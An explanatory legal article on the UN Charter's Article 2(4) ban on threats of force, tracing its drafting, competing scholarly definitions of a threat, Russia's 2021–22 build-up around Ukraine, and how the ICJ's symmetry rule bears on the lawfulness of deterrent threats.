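# The UN Charter's ban on threats of force and its coexistence with nuclear deterrence

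## What does Article 2(4) forbid, and why does it mention threats?

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the central rule of international law on war between states, forbids states to use or threaten armed force against one another. Governments signed the Charter at San Francisco on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb. The rule now binds 193 member states, nine of which hold nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Most of the nine openly describe these weapons as a deterrent, and a deterrent works by threat. For decades few lawyers asked how deterrence fits with the Charter's ban on threats. Sturchler, in *The Threat of Force in International Law*, one of the few book-length studies, calls the ban the "blind spot" of Article 2(4).

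### The words of the rule

Article 2(4) requires member states to "refrain in their international relations from the threat or use of ...". The final clause is a catch-all that refers to the purposes listed in Article 1, beginning with international peace and security.

The words "shall refrain" place a legal duty on states. According to *Elements of Prohibited Force* (Pobjie, 2024), an armed group cannot itself break Article 2(4), but a state that directs or backs one may. The phrase "international relations" excludes what a government does at home. When a United Nations committee studied the rule in Mexico City in 1964, the delegates who discussed the phrase generally agreed that it did not cover civil wars.

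"Force" in Article 2(4) means armed force, though the 1964 committee could not agree even on that. Britain cited the preparatory records of the San Francisco conference in support of this narrow meaning, while Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia, Ghana and India wanted the rule to cover political and economic pressure as well. The narrow meaning has since prevailed, and Sturchler accordingly places threats of economic or political sanctions outside the rule. A government that threatens to cut off a neighbour's gas therefore does not breach Article 2(4), though it may breach another obligation.

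The words about territory and independence are more disputed. Some lawyers have read them as limiting the ban, so that it might not cover a raid that takes no land and topples no government. Several delegates rejected this reading in 1964, telling the United Nations committee that the San Francisco conference had inserted the words to reassure small and weak states, not to give strong ones a pretext. Pobjie adds that the closing catch-all was included to prevent loopholes. The history favours the wide reading, though one delegate in 1964 thought the San Francisco discussions could support the narrow one.

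### The exceptions, the Council and the Court

A state may lawfully use force in two situations. The first is self-defence. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the "inherent right" of states to defend themselves or each other "if an armed attack occurs". The defending state must report to the Security Council at once, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Customary law adds that the force must be necessary and proportionate. Article 51 does not mention threats to use force in self-defence, which deterrence relies on.

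Some scholars deny that self-defence is an exception to the ban. *Back to San Francisco* (2018), a study of the Charter's drafting debates, argues that the drafters outlawed only unilateral force, so the ban never covered self-defence or action by the Security Council. The study concedes that this distinction may look semantic, but it has some bearing on threats. If defensive force was never banned, a state may need no special permission to promise to defend itself.

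The other lawful basis for force is a decision by the Security Council, a body of fifteen states. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council can determine that a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" exists. It can then order sanctions or, if those would not suffice, military action, and all UN members must carry out its decisions. The military measures can include "demonstrations", so the Council may order a show of force.

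The Security Council's term "threat to the peace" is much broader than "threat of force", and a dangerous situation can qualify even if no state has broken Article 2(4). Britain pointed out to the United Nations committee in 1964 that governments complaining of a breach of Article 2(4) had almost always framed the complaint in the Council's terms. The Council can therefore respond to a military threat without deciding whether it was unlawful, which is one reason there is so little case law on threats.

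The Security Council's five permanent members, the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, all have nuclear weapons. Under Article 27, any substantive decision needs nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members", so any one of the five can veto a proposal by voting against it. The article requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is pursuing peaceful settlement, so a permanent member may vote on enforcement measures against itself. These voting rules were not inevitable in 1945. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) traces the veto through earlier treaties and drafts, and shows that delegates argued over how far it should extend and which states should have it.

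Russia vetoed the Security Council's resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, and the matter moved to the General Assembly, where every member has one vote and no state has a veto (O'Connell, 2025). The Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters. On 2 March 2022, it voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore the invasion as a violation of Article 2(4) and demand a withdrawal.

The drafters of the United Nations Charter had planned a stronger system. Article 43 commits members to make armed forces available to the Security Council under special agreements, but no state has ever concluded one. Under the 1945 bargain, governments were to give up forcible self-help in return for collective protection, which they never fully received.

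Treaties bind only the states that join them. States outside the UN are therefore bound by the ban under customary law, as Pobjie explains. Customary law consists of rules that states follow in practice because they believe the law requires it, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. The ban on force also ranks above ordinary rules. *Article 2 (4)* (2024), a chapter in a leading commentary on the Charter, discusses it as *jus cogens*, a norm that no treaty can set aside. The delegates of 1964 had already described the whole principle, including the ban on threats, as peremptory in this sense.

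The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, interprets these rules through judgments and advisory opinions. Its judgments decide disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and Article 94 obliges the parties to comply. If the losing state refuses, the winner can go to the Security Council, where a veto may again block action. Advisory opinions, including the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, answer legal questions from UN bodies such as the General Assembly. They carry authority but are not binding.

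### How threats came into the text

Earlier treaties had dealt with war but largely not with threats. The Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, restricted war without abolishing it. Members agreed to submit serious disputes to arbitration, to a court or to the League's Council, and to wait three months after the outcome before going to war. If the Council members who were not parties to the dispute could not all agree on a report, League members kept the right to act as they thought necessary "for the maintenance of right and justice".

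The Covenant did mention threats. Article 11 declared "any war or threat of war" a concern of the whole League, and Article 10 required the Council to advise when a member faced a threat of aggression. But these clauses set out when the League should meet and did not prohibit threats. The economic sanctions in Article 16 applied to a member that went to war in breach of its promises, not to one that got its way by threats alone.

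Fifteen governments, including Germany, Italy and Japan, went further on war in the *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War (Kellogg-Briand Pact)* (1928). They condemned recourse to war for solving international controversies, renounced it "as an instrument of national policy", and agreed to settle their disputes only by peaceful means. The treaty did not mention threats of force.

Both texts depended on the word "war", and governments found they could avoid using it. Japan fought in Manchuria from 1931 and across China from 1937 without declaring war, and called each campaign an "incident". By 1945, Sturchler explains, the League's ban on war carried the stigma of failure. The Charter's drafters wanted "threat" and "force" to describe facts, so that no government could escape the ban by relabelling what its army was doing. On this account, they saw threats and force as parts of a single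 wrong and did not set out to write a separate law of threats.

The drafting records support this, mostly by how little they contain. The US State Department prepared the wording before the 1944 Dumbarton Oaks talks, where the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China planned the new organisation. The resulting proposals, whose text is in the United Nations' *Origin and Evolution*, already required members to refrain from "the threat or use of force". At San Francisco on 5 May 1945, the four powers proposed joint amendments to the paragraphs on sovereign equality and peaceful settlement, but not to the paragraph on force. The conference later added the words about territory and independence. One delegate called the phrasing of the rule "unhappy", but the records contain no definition of a threat. The delegates could not have openly debated how the rule applied to nuclear weapons,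 which were still secret.

So the reason for banning threats must lie largely in what states had gained by them. In 1854 Commodore Matthew Perry used his warships to obtain a treaty from Japan without a war, and European powers used the same method across Asia, Africa and South America. In 1938 Hitler obtained the Sudetenland, the German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia, by threatening to invade. A rule that banned only the use of force would allow such gains, and would favour states strong enough to get their way by threats alone. The same reasoning was later applied to treaties. Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state procured it by an unlawful threat or use of force.

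Delegates in 1964 told the United Nations committee that the Charter had taken a great step beyond the Kellogg-Briand Pact by extending the ban to force in general "and even to the threat of the use of force". They made little progress in defining what this covered. A few observed that a threat could be direct or indirect, and made through actions as well as words. One delegate asked whether an arms build-up or a foreign military base counted, but did not offer an answer. Czechoslovakia proposed a ban on propaganda "for striking the first nuclear blow".

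The committee's work led to the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations* of 1970. The Assembly repeated the wording of Article 2(4), called the threat or use of force a violation of international law, and ruled it out as a means of settling international issues. The Czechoslovak clause survived only as a duty to refrain from propaganda for wars of aggression, without its reference to a nuclear strike. A second declaration, in 1987, dealt only with refraining from the threat or use of force and described the principle as universal and binding. Neither declaration defines a threat. Assembly resolutions do not make law by themselves, but Pobjie treats these two as agreements among states about what the Charter means, which gives them weight in interpreting it.

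How much that omission matters is debatable. Some delegates in 1964 doubted that more drafting would help, because they blamed the UN's failures on states that would not support any system of law, not on unclear principles. Sturchler argues nearly the opposite, that nobody can convincingly condemn a state for crossing a line nobody has established, and that the lack of protest then makes the rule look even weaker. Sturchler's view is more convincing about threats, because governments have argued much less about what counts as a threat than about what counts as force.

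### Deterrence and compellence

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the study of threats its basic vocabulary in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A deterrent threat is meant to stop another party from doing something, as when a state says it will fight if its border is crossed. The party that makes the threat can then wait, for years if necessary, and if the threat works, nothing happens. A compellent threat is meant to make another party do something, such as hand over a province or withdraw an army. It usually needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can delay. The target also has to give way in public. For these reasons, Schelling thought compellence was generally harder than deterrence.

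Article 2(4) does not distinguish between threats meant to deter an action and threats meant to compel one. Most people feel a moral difference between a householder's warning and a robber's demand, but deterrence and compellence do not always correspond to defence and aggression. A state that seizes territory and then threatens anyone who tries to take it back is, in Schelling's terms, deterring.

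Nuclear deterrence is the extreme case. No state can reliably stop a large missile attack, so a nuclear-armed state tries to make sure that nobody will want to launch one. If an attacker stands to gain *G*, expects retaliation with probability *p*, and would lose *C* from it, the threat deters when *p* × *C* is greater than *G*. Nuclear weapons make *C* so large that even a modest *p* may be enough, but if *p* falls to zero, the size of the arsenal no longer matters. For the threat to be credible, the attacker must believe that some of the weapons would survive a first strike and that the victim's leaders would use them, even though retaliation by then could save nobody and might bring a second attack. States constantly try to reinforce both beliefs by keeping submarines on patrol and forces on alert, and by publishing their doctrines. These standing arrangements make up a state's deterrent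 posture, which can deter only if it threatens someone.

The Cold War made it respectable to counter aggression with threats almost as soon as the Charter took effect. Washington had concluded from the Sudetenland crisis that states must resist aggressors early, and because vetoes paralysed the Security Council, this meant making threats of its own. The Sudetenland crisis thus became the standard argument for making threats, although it also best illustrates why a ban on them was needed. Once the Soviet Union and others had nuclear weapons, reliance on threats, in Sturchler's words, "turned from a strategy of preference into one of survival".

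The rule against threats has coexisted since 1945 with a security system built on them, and many of the same governments have upheld both. Governments did not repeal the rule or ask to be excused from it, and Sturchler found no claims that overriding security concerns should make threats lawful. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 and the Warsaw Pact of 1955 both repeated the ban on the threat or use of force in their first articles. The two alliances then spent more than three decades with nuclear arsenals aimed at each other.

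## What counts as a threat of force?

The Charter bans threats of force without defining them, so lawyers have proposed their own definitions. Roscini (2007), in *Threats of armed force and contemporary international law*, surveys these and says the most quoted is probably the one the British lawyer Ian Brownlie gave in 1963. Brownlie defined a threat as "an express or implied promise by a government of a resort to force" if another state rejects its demands.

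In *Threats of Force* (1988), Romana Sadurska put more weight on the target. She described a threat as a message meant to cause apprehension and so bring about "a genuine reduction in the range of choices otherwise available to states". Her account usually agrees with Brownlie's, but a lawyer who follows it looks at how the message affected the people who received it, as well as for a promise and a demand.

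Sturchler's 2007 book links threats to related duties, such as the duty to negotiate without military pressure, and identifies coercion and imminence as the main qualities of a threat, but it does not settle on a single definition. In his view, a threat also needs "a peg of dispute", because a message unconnected with any dispute usually seems meaningless.

Most of these accounts assume that a threat comes with a demand. Roscini disagrees, and asks why a "delirious dictator" who promises to annihilate a country should escape the ban merely because the victim is given no way to avoid attack. Those who require a demand would exclude Iranian calls to wipe out Israel, or a North Korean call to sink Japan, as too general to put pressure on any particular decision. Roscini's argument is stronger, because Article 2(4) does not mention demands, and a government that expects destruction must arm,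 find allies or move its people, which is a loss of choice in Sadurska's sense.

Roscini's own definition has a different drawback because it covers only promises of *unlawful* force. Under this definition, a state that promises to defend itself makes no threat. It is clearer to ask first whether a state has made a threat and then whether the law allows it.

### The Commission's abandoned draft

The International Law Commission, a UN body of independent jurists, came closest to an official definition. It had been working on and off since the early 1950s on a criminal code for offences against peace, and in 1991 it provisionally adopted an article on the "threat of aggression". The article, which the Commission later removed, covered "declarations, communications, demonstrations of force or any other measures" that gave a government "good reason" to believe that another state was seriously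 contemplating aggression against it (International Law Commission, 1995).

This wording did not require a demand, although the Commission's 1989 commentary had mentioned one. But it covered only threats of aggression, the gravest kind of unlawful force, so a threat to carry out a small raid might have fallen outside it. The words "good reason" meant that a government's own alarm would not be enough. According to the commentary, an impartial third party had to be able to verify the threat.

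In 1995 the member in charge of the project cut the list of crimes in the code from twelve to six, removing the threat of aggression along with intervention, colonial domination, apartheid, the use of mercenaries and severe damage to the environment. Some governments had opposed or criticised these provisions. Many members of the Commission agreed to drop the article on threats because of the "nebulous character of the underlying concept" and because it lacked the rigour of criminal law, though at least one wanted to keep it. The final code of 1996 did not include the threat of aggression.

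The Commission was writing criminal law, and its article would have allowed a court to sentence a leader who ordered a threat. Criminal law must define precisely what people may not do, but a duty that binds states can be looser. The episode therefore does not show that nobody can define a threat, though lawyers sometimes cite it as evidence of that. Politics also played a part, since few governments had sent comments and developing countries had generally sent none.

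Sturchler blames the vagueness more on neglect than on the word "threat" itself, since governments did make progress on defining force. In 1974 the General Assembly adopted a definition of aggression that lists acts such as invasion, bombardment and blockade. In 1995 several members of the Commission still found that definition too vague for a criminal court. Even so, governments can argue from its list of examples, and they have never agreed on a similar list for threats.

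### Explicit and implicit threats

Threats are usually divided by form into explicit threats, made in words, and implicit ones, made through military action. *Prohibition of Threats of Force* (Kleczkowska, 2023) examines an unusually explicit threat from October 1998, when NATO's Secretary General, Javier Solana, announced that the alliance had "legitimate grounds" to threaten force against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, and if necessary to use it. The classic explicit threat is the ultimatum, which names a demand, a deadline and a penalty. A Hague Convention of 1907 required states to issue a declaration of war or an ultimatum before they began fighting. Roscini points out that since 1945 an ultimatum has been lawful only if it complies with the Charter.

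Threats are better classified by how much the target has to infer than by whether they are made in words or actions. A government that makes an explicit threat says what it will do and often when. With an implicit threat, the target has to infer these things from the forces it faces, the dispute and the other side's past conduct. Words can be veiled. In a pamphlet on Kashmir, the Indian government promised patience but added that "there is a limit to patience and tolerance", which Pakistan told the Security Council in 1962 was a threat of force. Conversely, an army's movements can make a threat clear without any statement.

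This uncertainty helps the state that creates it, because that state can apply pressure and deny doing so. The denial may also persuade other governments to stay out of the matter.

### The elements of a threat

Recent legal scholarship offers a test for implicit threats with four objective elements: credibility, gravity, imminence and a message that targets another state's decisions. The test also has a subjective element, apprehension, which means that the target must perceive the threat. An explicit threat normally makes the message and its target obvious, so most of the difficulty lies in interpreting military conduct.

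On this approach, a state uses force by acting but threatens it by communicating. Secret plans for an invasion are therefore not a threat, because they put no pressure on anyone. Roscini likewise distinguishes a state planning an attack, which often hides its intentions, from one making a threat, which needs the target to know them. The message must also concern armed force, so Venezuela's 2023 referendum on annexing Essequibo, a region that Guyana governs, was not by itself a threat of force.

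The presence of troops can convey a threat, but usually does not. A base that has stood for decades attracts little notice, whereas a rapid build-up near a border stands out by its size, equipment, position and timing. Military exercises are usually routine. To help neighbours recognise routine exercises, European and North American states agreed in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 and the later Vienna Document to announce large exercises, invite observers and accept inspections. A state that skips these steps makes its exercise look more like preparation for war.

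A threat of force also needs an identifiable target. *The threat of Russia's force in Ukraine* (Jankovic and Roeben, 2024) adopts a standard set out by the European Union's fact-finding mission on the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia. Under this standard, military activity shows hostile intent when it is "non-routine, suspiciously timed, scaled up, intensified, geographically proximate", when it rehearses the likely clash, and when observers can easily connect it to a foreign-policy message. A general fear of a powerful neighbour does not meet this standard. Lawyers disagree about whether a nuclear posture has a target in this sense.

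Credibility is the likelihood that the state will do what it threatens. The Georgia mission thought a threat credible when "it appears rational that it may be implemented". The evidence includes an existing dispute, the state's record, its military capacity and its distance from the target. Jankovic and Roeben ask, for example, whether anyone would treat a rise in Swiss military spending like a rise in spending by a state with a history of military action.

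Whether something counts as a threat must depend on how it appears, not on what the threatening government privately intends, because a successful bluff coerces its target just as well as a sincere threat. The UN Secretary-General made a similar point in 1952, comparing a threat of force to a threat to kill, which a person may make only to intimidate, without ever meaning to carry it out.

Gravity concerns how much force the state is threatening. A threat to invade clearly qualifies, but scholars disagree about threats of minor force because they disagree about whether Article 2(4) covers minor force at all. According to *Elements of 'Use of Force'* (Pobjie 2024), Olivier Corten and Mary Ellen O'Connell think the ban has a lower limit. O'Connell would exclude a shot across a ship's bow, and even the depth charges and mines Sweden used in 1982 to try to force a submarine to the surface. Tom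 Ruys thinks there is no such limit, and Pobjie agrees but treats gravity as one of several signs that an act is a use of force. If O'Connell is right, a coastguard that threatens to fire a warning shot is not threatening "force" in the Charter's sense.

The law does not grade unlawful threats by seriousness. Swaine (2025) observes in *Prohibiting Threats of Aggression* that the rules on using force single out aggression as an especially serious wrong, while the rules on threats make no such distinction. In principle, a threat to sink a patrol boat violates the same rule in the same way as a threat to destroy a capital.

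Testing gravity and credibility separately is also a problem, because a government under threat weighs the probability of force together with the harm it would do, as in the inequality for deterrence. It may give in to a threat that carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of nuclear attack, yet ignore a near-certain border skirmish. A fixed minimum for credibility could therefore miss some of the most coercive threats.

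Imminence distinguishes a threat from a risk that might materialise one day. A threat can be imminent without a specified date, since implicit threats rarely include one. On this approach, Iran's nuclear programme was a latent danger but not yet a threat of force at the time of the 2015 agreement that limited it.

Imminence is harder to apply to deterrent threats, which may stand for decades. Most are not imminent if the word means that force is likely soon, but many are if it means that force would follow promptly once the target crossed the line. The second reading fits the ordinary meaning of a threat better, because a conditional promise of force can restrict a government's choices even if the condition is never met. The first has the practical advantage that it does not make every tense relationship between armed states a continuing breach of the Charter.

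Apprehension is the least stable element. Whether the target noticed matters because a message that nobody receives cannot coerce. During the negotiations on the 1970 Friendly Relations declaration, Chile proposed to define a threat as an action that tends to produce "a justified fear" in another state. Without the word "justified", a nervous government could turn any military exercise into a violation, and a stoical one could excuse a real threat by dismissing it. Supporters of the five-part test accept this, and allow the reactions of other states, a court or the Security Council to confirm or correct the target's view. They even hold that a threat remains unlawful if the target deliberately ignores it, as long as an impartial observer could recognise it. On that view, apprehension is hardly a separate requirement and serves instead as one piece of evidence that the other elements are present.

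### Warnings, offers, parades and military strength

A threat differs from a warning because the state making it controls whether the harm occurs. If one government tells a second that a third is about to attack it, the first has not made a threat, because it cannot decide whether the attack takes place. Roscini's definition therefore requires that the threatened force depend on the will of the threatening state. The label a government uses is irrelevant, so "We warn you that our army will respond" is a threat.

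Offers are harder to separate from threats, because both can take the form "if you do this, we will do that". In the 1969 essay *Coercion*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick suggested comparing the proposal with a baseline, the normal and expected course of events. The proposal is a threat if it would make the other party worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would make them better off. Nozick recognised that "expected" could mean either likely or morally required, and that the two meanings may give different answers.

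A state that masses an army on its neighbour's border and then proposes to withdraw it in return for a treaty is making a threat. The proposal looks like an offer only when compared with the day before, when the troops were already there. International law supports comparing it instead with a normal situation, in which the neighbour faces no invasion, because every state has a right not to be invaded and should not have to make concessions to keep that right. By contrast, a state that offers aid in return for a military base is making a real offer, because the other side had no right to the aid.

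Military parades rarely count as threats of force, even when warlike speeches accompany them, as in Iran or North Korea. States use them to show strength to audiences at home and abroad, usually without demanding anything of anyone in particular.

Military strength alone is also not a threat of force. States may buy weapons, raise their military budgets and recruit soldiers, and the International Court of Justice has found no general rule that limits a sovereign state's armaments. There may be exceptions where the purpose is plain, as with Nazi Germany's war economy, which broke the Treaty of Versailles. *'All Options Are on the Table'*, a paper on the legality of nuclear threats, however, counts an increase in a state's nuclear stockpile as an implicit threat. A larger stockpile may well alarm rivals, but if their alarm were enough to make it a threat, almost any rearmament would break Article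 2(4), including rearmament by a state that feared attack.

### Russia's build-up around Ukraine

From late 2021 Russia gathered between 100,000 and 190,000 soldiers around Ukraine, according to estimates that Jankovic and Roeben cite. Russian officials repeatedly denied any plan to invade. When the Security Council met on 31 January 2022, Russia and China voted against holding the debate, ten members voted for it, and India, Gabon and Kenya abstained. Russia's representative argued that deploying troops on Russian territory was a domestic matter and not a threat, and China supported this view. Russia invaded on 24 February.

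The forces did not look like those of an ordinary exercise. NATO's Secretary General, Jens Stoltenberg, drew attention to their medical units, command posts and logistics, which an army needs if it expects to fight. Ukraine's ambassador to the UN listed missile divisions, air defences and advanced fighters, as well as landing ships and minesweepers exercising in the Black Sea. Jankovic and Roeben add that Russia disregarded the transparency measures of the Helsinki Final Act and the Vienna Document. President Vladimir Putin and other officials had also implied in statements that Russia was ready to use force if it did not get what it wanted. Together, these facts are strong evidence of a military message.

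The Russian build-up was clearly directed at Ukraine. Troops were stationed to the country's east and south-east, and Russian forces were exercising in Belarus to the north, within reach of Kyiv. The build-up may also have been directed at NATO, to discourage it from admitting new members.

The threat was also credible. Russia had a long-running dispute with Ukraine over Ukraine's ties to the West, and its military doctrine described NATO's eastward expansion as a main external danger. It bordered Ukraine and had one of the world's largest armies. It had seized Crimea in 2014, at first denying that its soldiers were involved, which gave other governments good reason to discount its denials in 2022. The threat was also grave, because an invasion by a force of this size would be aggression under any definition.

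Evidence that a Russian attack was imminent grew stronger over time. In late 2021 the head of Ukraine's military intelligence, Kyrylo Budanov, predicted an attack by the end of January, with air strikes, landings from the sea and an incursion through Belarus. By February the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, was saying that an invasion could begin at any time. Blinken's statements were warnings, not threats, because the United States did not control Russia's army.

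The case is weakest on apprehension. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, urged the world "not to panic" and asked anyone with firm information about an invasion to share it. A spokesman for Ukraine's foreign ministry called the American decision to withdraw diplomats' families premature. Zelensky may have doubted the intelligence, or believed it and feared that panic would hurt the economy. Other governments were divided. The United States, Britain and Canada withdrew some embassy staff or their families, and Japan, Israel and Saudi Arabia eventually told their citizens to leave. The European Union kept its diplomats in Kyiv, and Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, called an invasion unrealistic.

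Jankovic and Roeben admit that such divided outside opinion has limited value, but still conclude that the threat was "clear and present". That conclusion is sound if apprehension means good reason for fear. If it means that the target's leader must openly express fear, Russia would have stayed within the law because Zelensky tried to keep people calm, and the rule cannot be meant to allow that.

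A more serious objection is that the build-up may have been preparation for an attack more than a threat to Ukraine, if Putin had already decided to invade and wanted the denials to be believed. The invasion does not settle the question, since it fits both a failed threat and a concealed plan. But a state can threaten and prepare at the same time. Roscini notes that Japan's threats against French Indochina in 1940 and 1941 were themselves part of its preparations for a wider war. Russia could likewise have been pressing for concessions while it prepared to attack, and its statements about Ukraine and NATO suggest that it was.

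A state may normally station its army wherever it likes within its borders, so Russia's main argument, that troops on its own soil were its own affair, is partly right. But that right does not include threatening a neighbour with those troops. In 1994 the Security Council condemned Iraq for moving forces towards Kuwait, although they were still inside Iraq. Russia's argument also did not cover the troops in Belarus or those in Crimea, which most states regard as Ukrainian.

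Twenty days before Russia invaded Ukraine, the German international lawyer Anne Peters argued that Russia had already made an unlawful threat of force. In *Russia's Threat to Ukraine a Violation of International Law*, written on 4 February, Peters (2022) inferred from the timing, location and exceptional nature of Russia's manoeuvres that it was declaring its willingness to use force for political ends. She found that this threat breached each part of Article 2(4). It was directed against Ukraine's territorial integrity, which Russia had already violated in Crimea, and against Ukraine's political independence, because Russia wanted to stop it from joining NATO, a choice that belongs to a sovereign state. It also conflicted with the purposes of the UN, which include the self-determination of peoples.

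Peters also had to explain why the Western troops and weapons then moving east were not an equivalent threat. Nobody could yet know how Western governments would respond to an attack, so Peters looked at who was driving the escalation. The Georgia mission had used this approach to find that both Russia and Georgia had made unlawful threats before their war in 2008. Applying it here, Peters judged the Western deployments lawful because they were a reaction to Russia's build-up. Russia could reply that its build-up was itself a reaction to NATO's expansion, so the argument depends on how far back one traces the escalation. Peters answered that membership of a defensive alliance does not threaten anyone with aggression, let alone amount to an armed attack.

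## When is it lawful to threaten force?

A defensive alliance can make threats even if, as Peters answers, it threatens nobody with aggression. NATO's members promise to fight anyone who attacks one of them, and a conditional promise to use force is a threat in the ordinary sense. So some threats must be lawful, and most lawyers who try to say which begin with paragraph 47 of the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The Court held that if a use of force would be illegal "for whatever reason", "the threat to use such force will likewise be illegal" (the symmetry rule). Its own examples of unlawful threats were a threat of force to obtain another state's territory and a threat to make that state follow or not follow "certain political or economic paths".

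Brownlie stated the rule in 1963, before the Court did. Kleczkowska (2023), in *Threats of Force and International Law*, finds that the overwhelming majority of states and scholars accept it. Governments that endorsed it in their arguments to the Court included the United States, Britain and France, which were defending their nuclear weapons, and Malaysia and Nauru, which wanted the Court to declare such weapons illegal. The Court noted that no state, whatever its view of deterrence, had claimed a right to threaten force that it could not lawfully use. This agreement between opponents is better evidence for the rule than the Court's very brief reasoning.

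The Court said that a threat of unlawful force is unlawful, and that a declared readiness to use force can be lawful only if the force would comply with the Charter. These statements are equivalent, and neither establishes that a threat of *lawful* force is always lawful. Green and Grimal (2011), in *The Threat of Force as an Action in Self-Defense Under International Law*, read the Court's paragraph as covering that as well, and Sturchler writes that any justification for using force also justifies threatening it. They are probably right, since it would be odd if a state could lawfully fight off an invader but could not lawfully say beforehand that it would.

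### The two parts of a threat

Most threats can be written as "if X happens, we will do F", where X is an event and F is a use of force. Demands fit this form too, with X as the target's refusal. Under the symmetry rule, a threat is lawful if the state could lawfully do F once X had happened.

A threat is unlawful if either part fails to meet its conditions. X must be a ground for force, either an armed attack or a situation in which the Security Council has authorised force. In self-defence, F must also be a necessary and proportionate response to X. Force is necessary if no reasonable peaceful alternative remains. It is proportionate if it is no more than is needed to stop the attack, which may be more or less force than the attacker used. The International Court of Justice added that even proportionate force must comply with humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit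 weapons.

A state that says "Give us the province by Friday, or our army will take it" makes an unlawful threat, however little force it has in mind, because a refusal to hand over land is no ground for force. But a compellent threat, even one that demands territory, can be lawful if it is meant to undo an attack. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, warned that Britain would remove the Argentine forces if they did not leave. Britain was responding to the continued occupation of territory taken by an armed attack, and Green and Grimal report that its threats drew almost no international criticism.

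The simplest lawful threat is a promise to repel an invasion. If a government says "If your army crosses our border, we will drive it back", it is threatening to respond to an armed attack with only the force that defence requires. Kleczkowska would not allow even this until the invasion had begun. On this strict view, a state may threaten force only when it already has legal grounds to use it, because a freedom to answer threats with threats could seriously undermine peace. The worry is reasonable, but the strict view would outlaw the promise during the only period in which it could prevent a war. The view is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 47, where the Court was discussing states that signal an intention to use force "if certain events occur". The more natural reading is that the lawfulness of the threat depends on whether the force would be lawful once those events had occurred.

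A promise of excessive retaliation is unlawful because of its second part, the force it promises. Suppose a government says, "If you shell our border posts, we will destroy your capital." Even if the shelling is serious enough to be an armed attack, destroying a city goes far beyond what is needed to stop it, and would kill civilians whom humanitarian law protects. Under the symmetry rule, the government cannot defend its threat by arguing that only a terrible one will deter its neighbour, because the test is whether the force would be lawful, not whether the threat works.

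When a state answers a threat with a threat of its own, the lawfulness of its answer depends on the condition it sets. "If you attack us, we will strike back" is a promise of self-defence, and would be lawful even if the other side had threatened nothing. "Stop threatening us, or we will attack" threatens force if the other side merely continues its threat. Such force could be lawful only if a state may defend itself before it is attacked, which lawyers call anticipatory self-defence. Many states and scholars reject that doctrine altogether, and those who accept it generally require that a grave attack be imminent.

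After North Korea shelled the island of Yeonpyeong in 2010, South Korea's incoming defence minister promised air strikes "if North Korea provokes again". Green and Grimal treat this threat as purely defensive, although "provokes" is broader than "attacks" and could cover incidents too small to justify an air raid. In another of their cases, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and then threatened to attack similar installations elsewhere in the region. Those threats, by contrast, were not conditional on anyone attacking Israel, and in 1983 the UN General Assembly declared that any such threat violated the Charter.

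### The case against symmetry

In 1988, eight years before the Court's opinion, Sadurska argued against treating threats and force alike. Her argument, as Smith (2018) describes it in *Post-1996 Scholarly Interpretations of the Legal Status of Threat of Force*, is that the Charter bans threats to prevent instability and human rights abuses. A threat rarely does as much damage as an attack, and it may take the place of one. It should therefore count as a violation only if it has consequences like those of unlawful force, such as endangering peace or causing massive violations of human rights.

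Sadurska also claimed that governments already judge threats in this way. On this account, they tolerate a threat if it protects a state's security without violating the target's self-determination, vindicates a right the state has been denied, or prudently balances the state's own interests against those of the wider community. One of Sadurska's examples was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States threatened to use force against ships carrying weapons to Cuba. No armed attack had occurred, so the threat is difficult to justify under the symmetry rule. France and other states supported the threat in the Security Council, and the crisis ended without a war.

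Critics answer that a useful threat can still be unlawful. Smith reports that Roscini also fears each side's threat will provoke a larger one until fighting breaks out. Sturchler disputes the evidence from state practice because a government's silence about another's threat does not necessarily mean approval, and because dissent has grown with the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of states outside the Cold War alliances. Smith adds that it is notoriously difficult to prove that a threat made conflict less likely.

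Judging threats by their results has a further problem. The most successful threat is one the target obeys at once, so a strong state that coerces a weak one without firing a shot will appear to have kept the peace. Sadurska's condition about self-determination is meant to exclude such cases, but it is easy to manipulate. Hitler, for example, presented his demand for the Sudetenland as a claim to self-determination for the Germans who lived there.

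Sadurska is still right that threatening a city is less bad than bombing it. Swaine finds that the legal rules on threats and on force are "increasingly decoupled", partly because of bureaucratic history and partly because the two wrongs differ. The law can apply the same test of legality to both and still reflect this difference by attaching milder consequences to an unlawful threat, much as criminal law punishes a threat to kill less severely than a killing.

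### Can a threat itself be self-defence?

Governments that threaten force usually say that they *will* act in self-defence if attacked. They do not claim that the threat is already an act of self-defence. Green and Grimal argue that it can be, because Article 51 does not require self-defence to involve fighting. If Article 51 provides an exception to Article 2(4), that exception can cover threats as well as force.

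They find some support in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Albania had fired on British warships in the channel, and Britain later sent others through with their crews at action stations. The International Court of Justice accepted that Britain wanted to display enough force to stop Albania from firing again, and it found no violation of Albania's sovereignty. The Court did not mention self-defence in that finding, however, and some judges have criticised the idea. In 2004 Judge Rosalyn Higgins doubted that measures without force, such as the barrier Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory, could fall under Article 51 at all.

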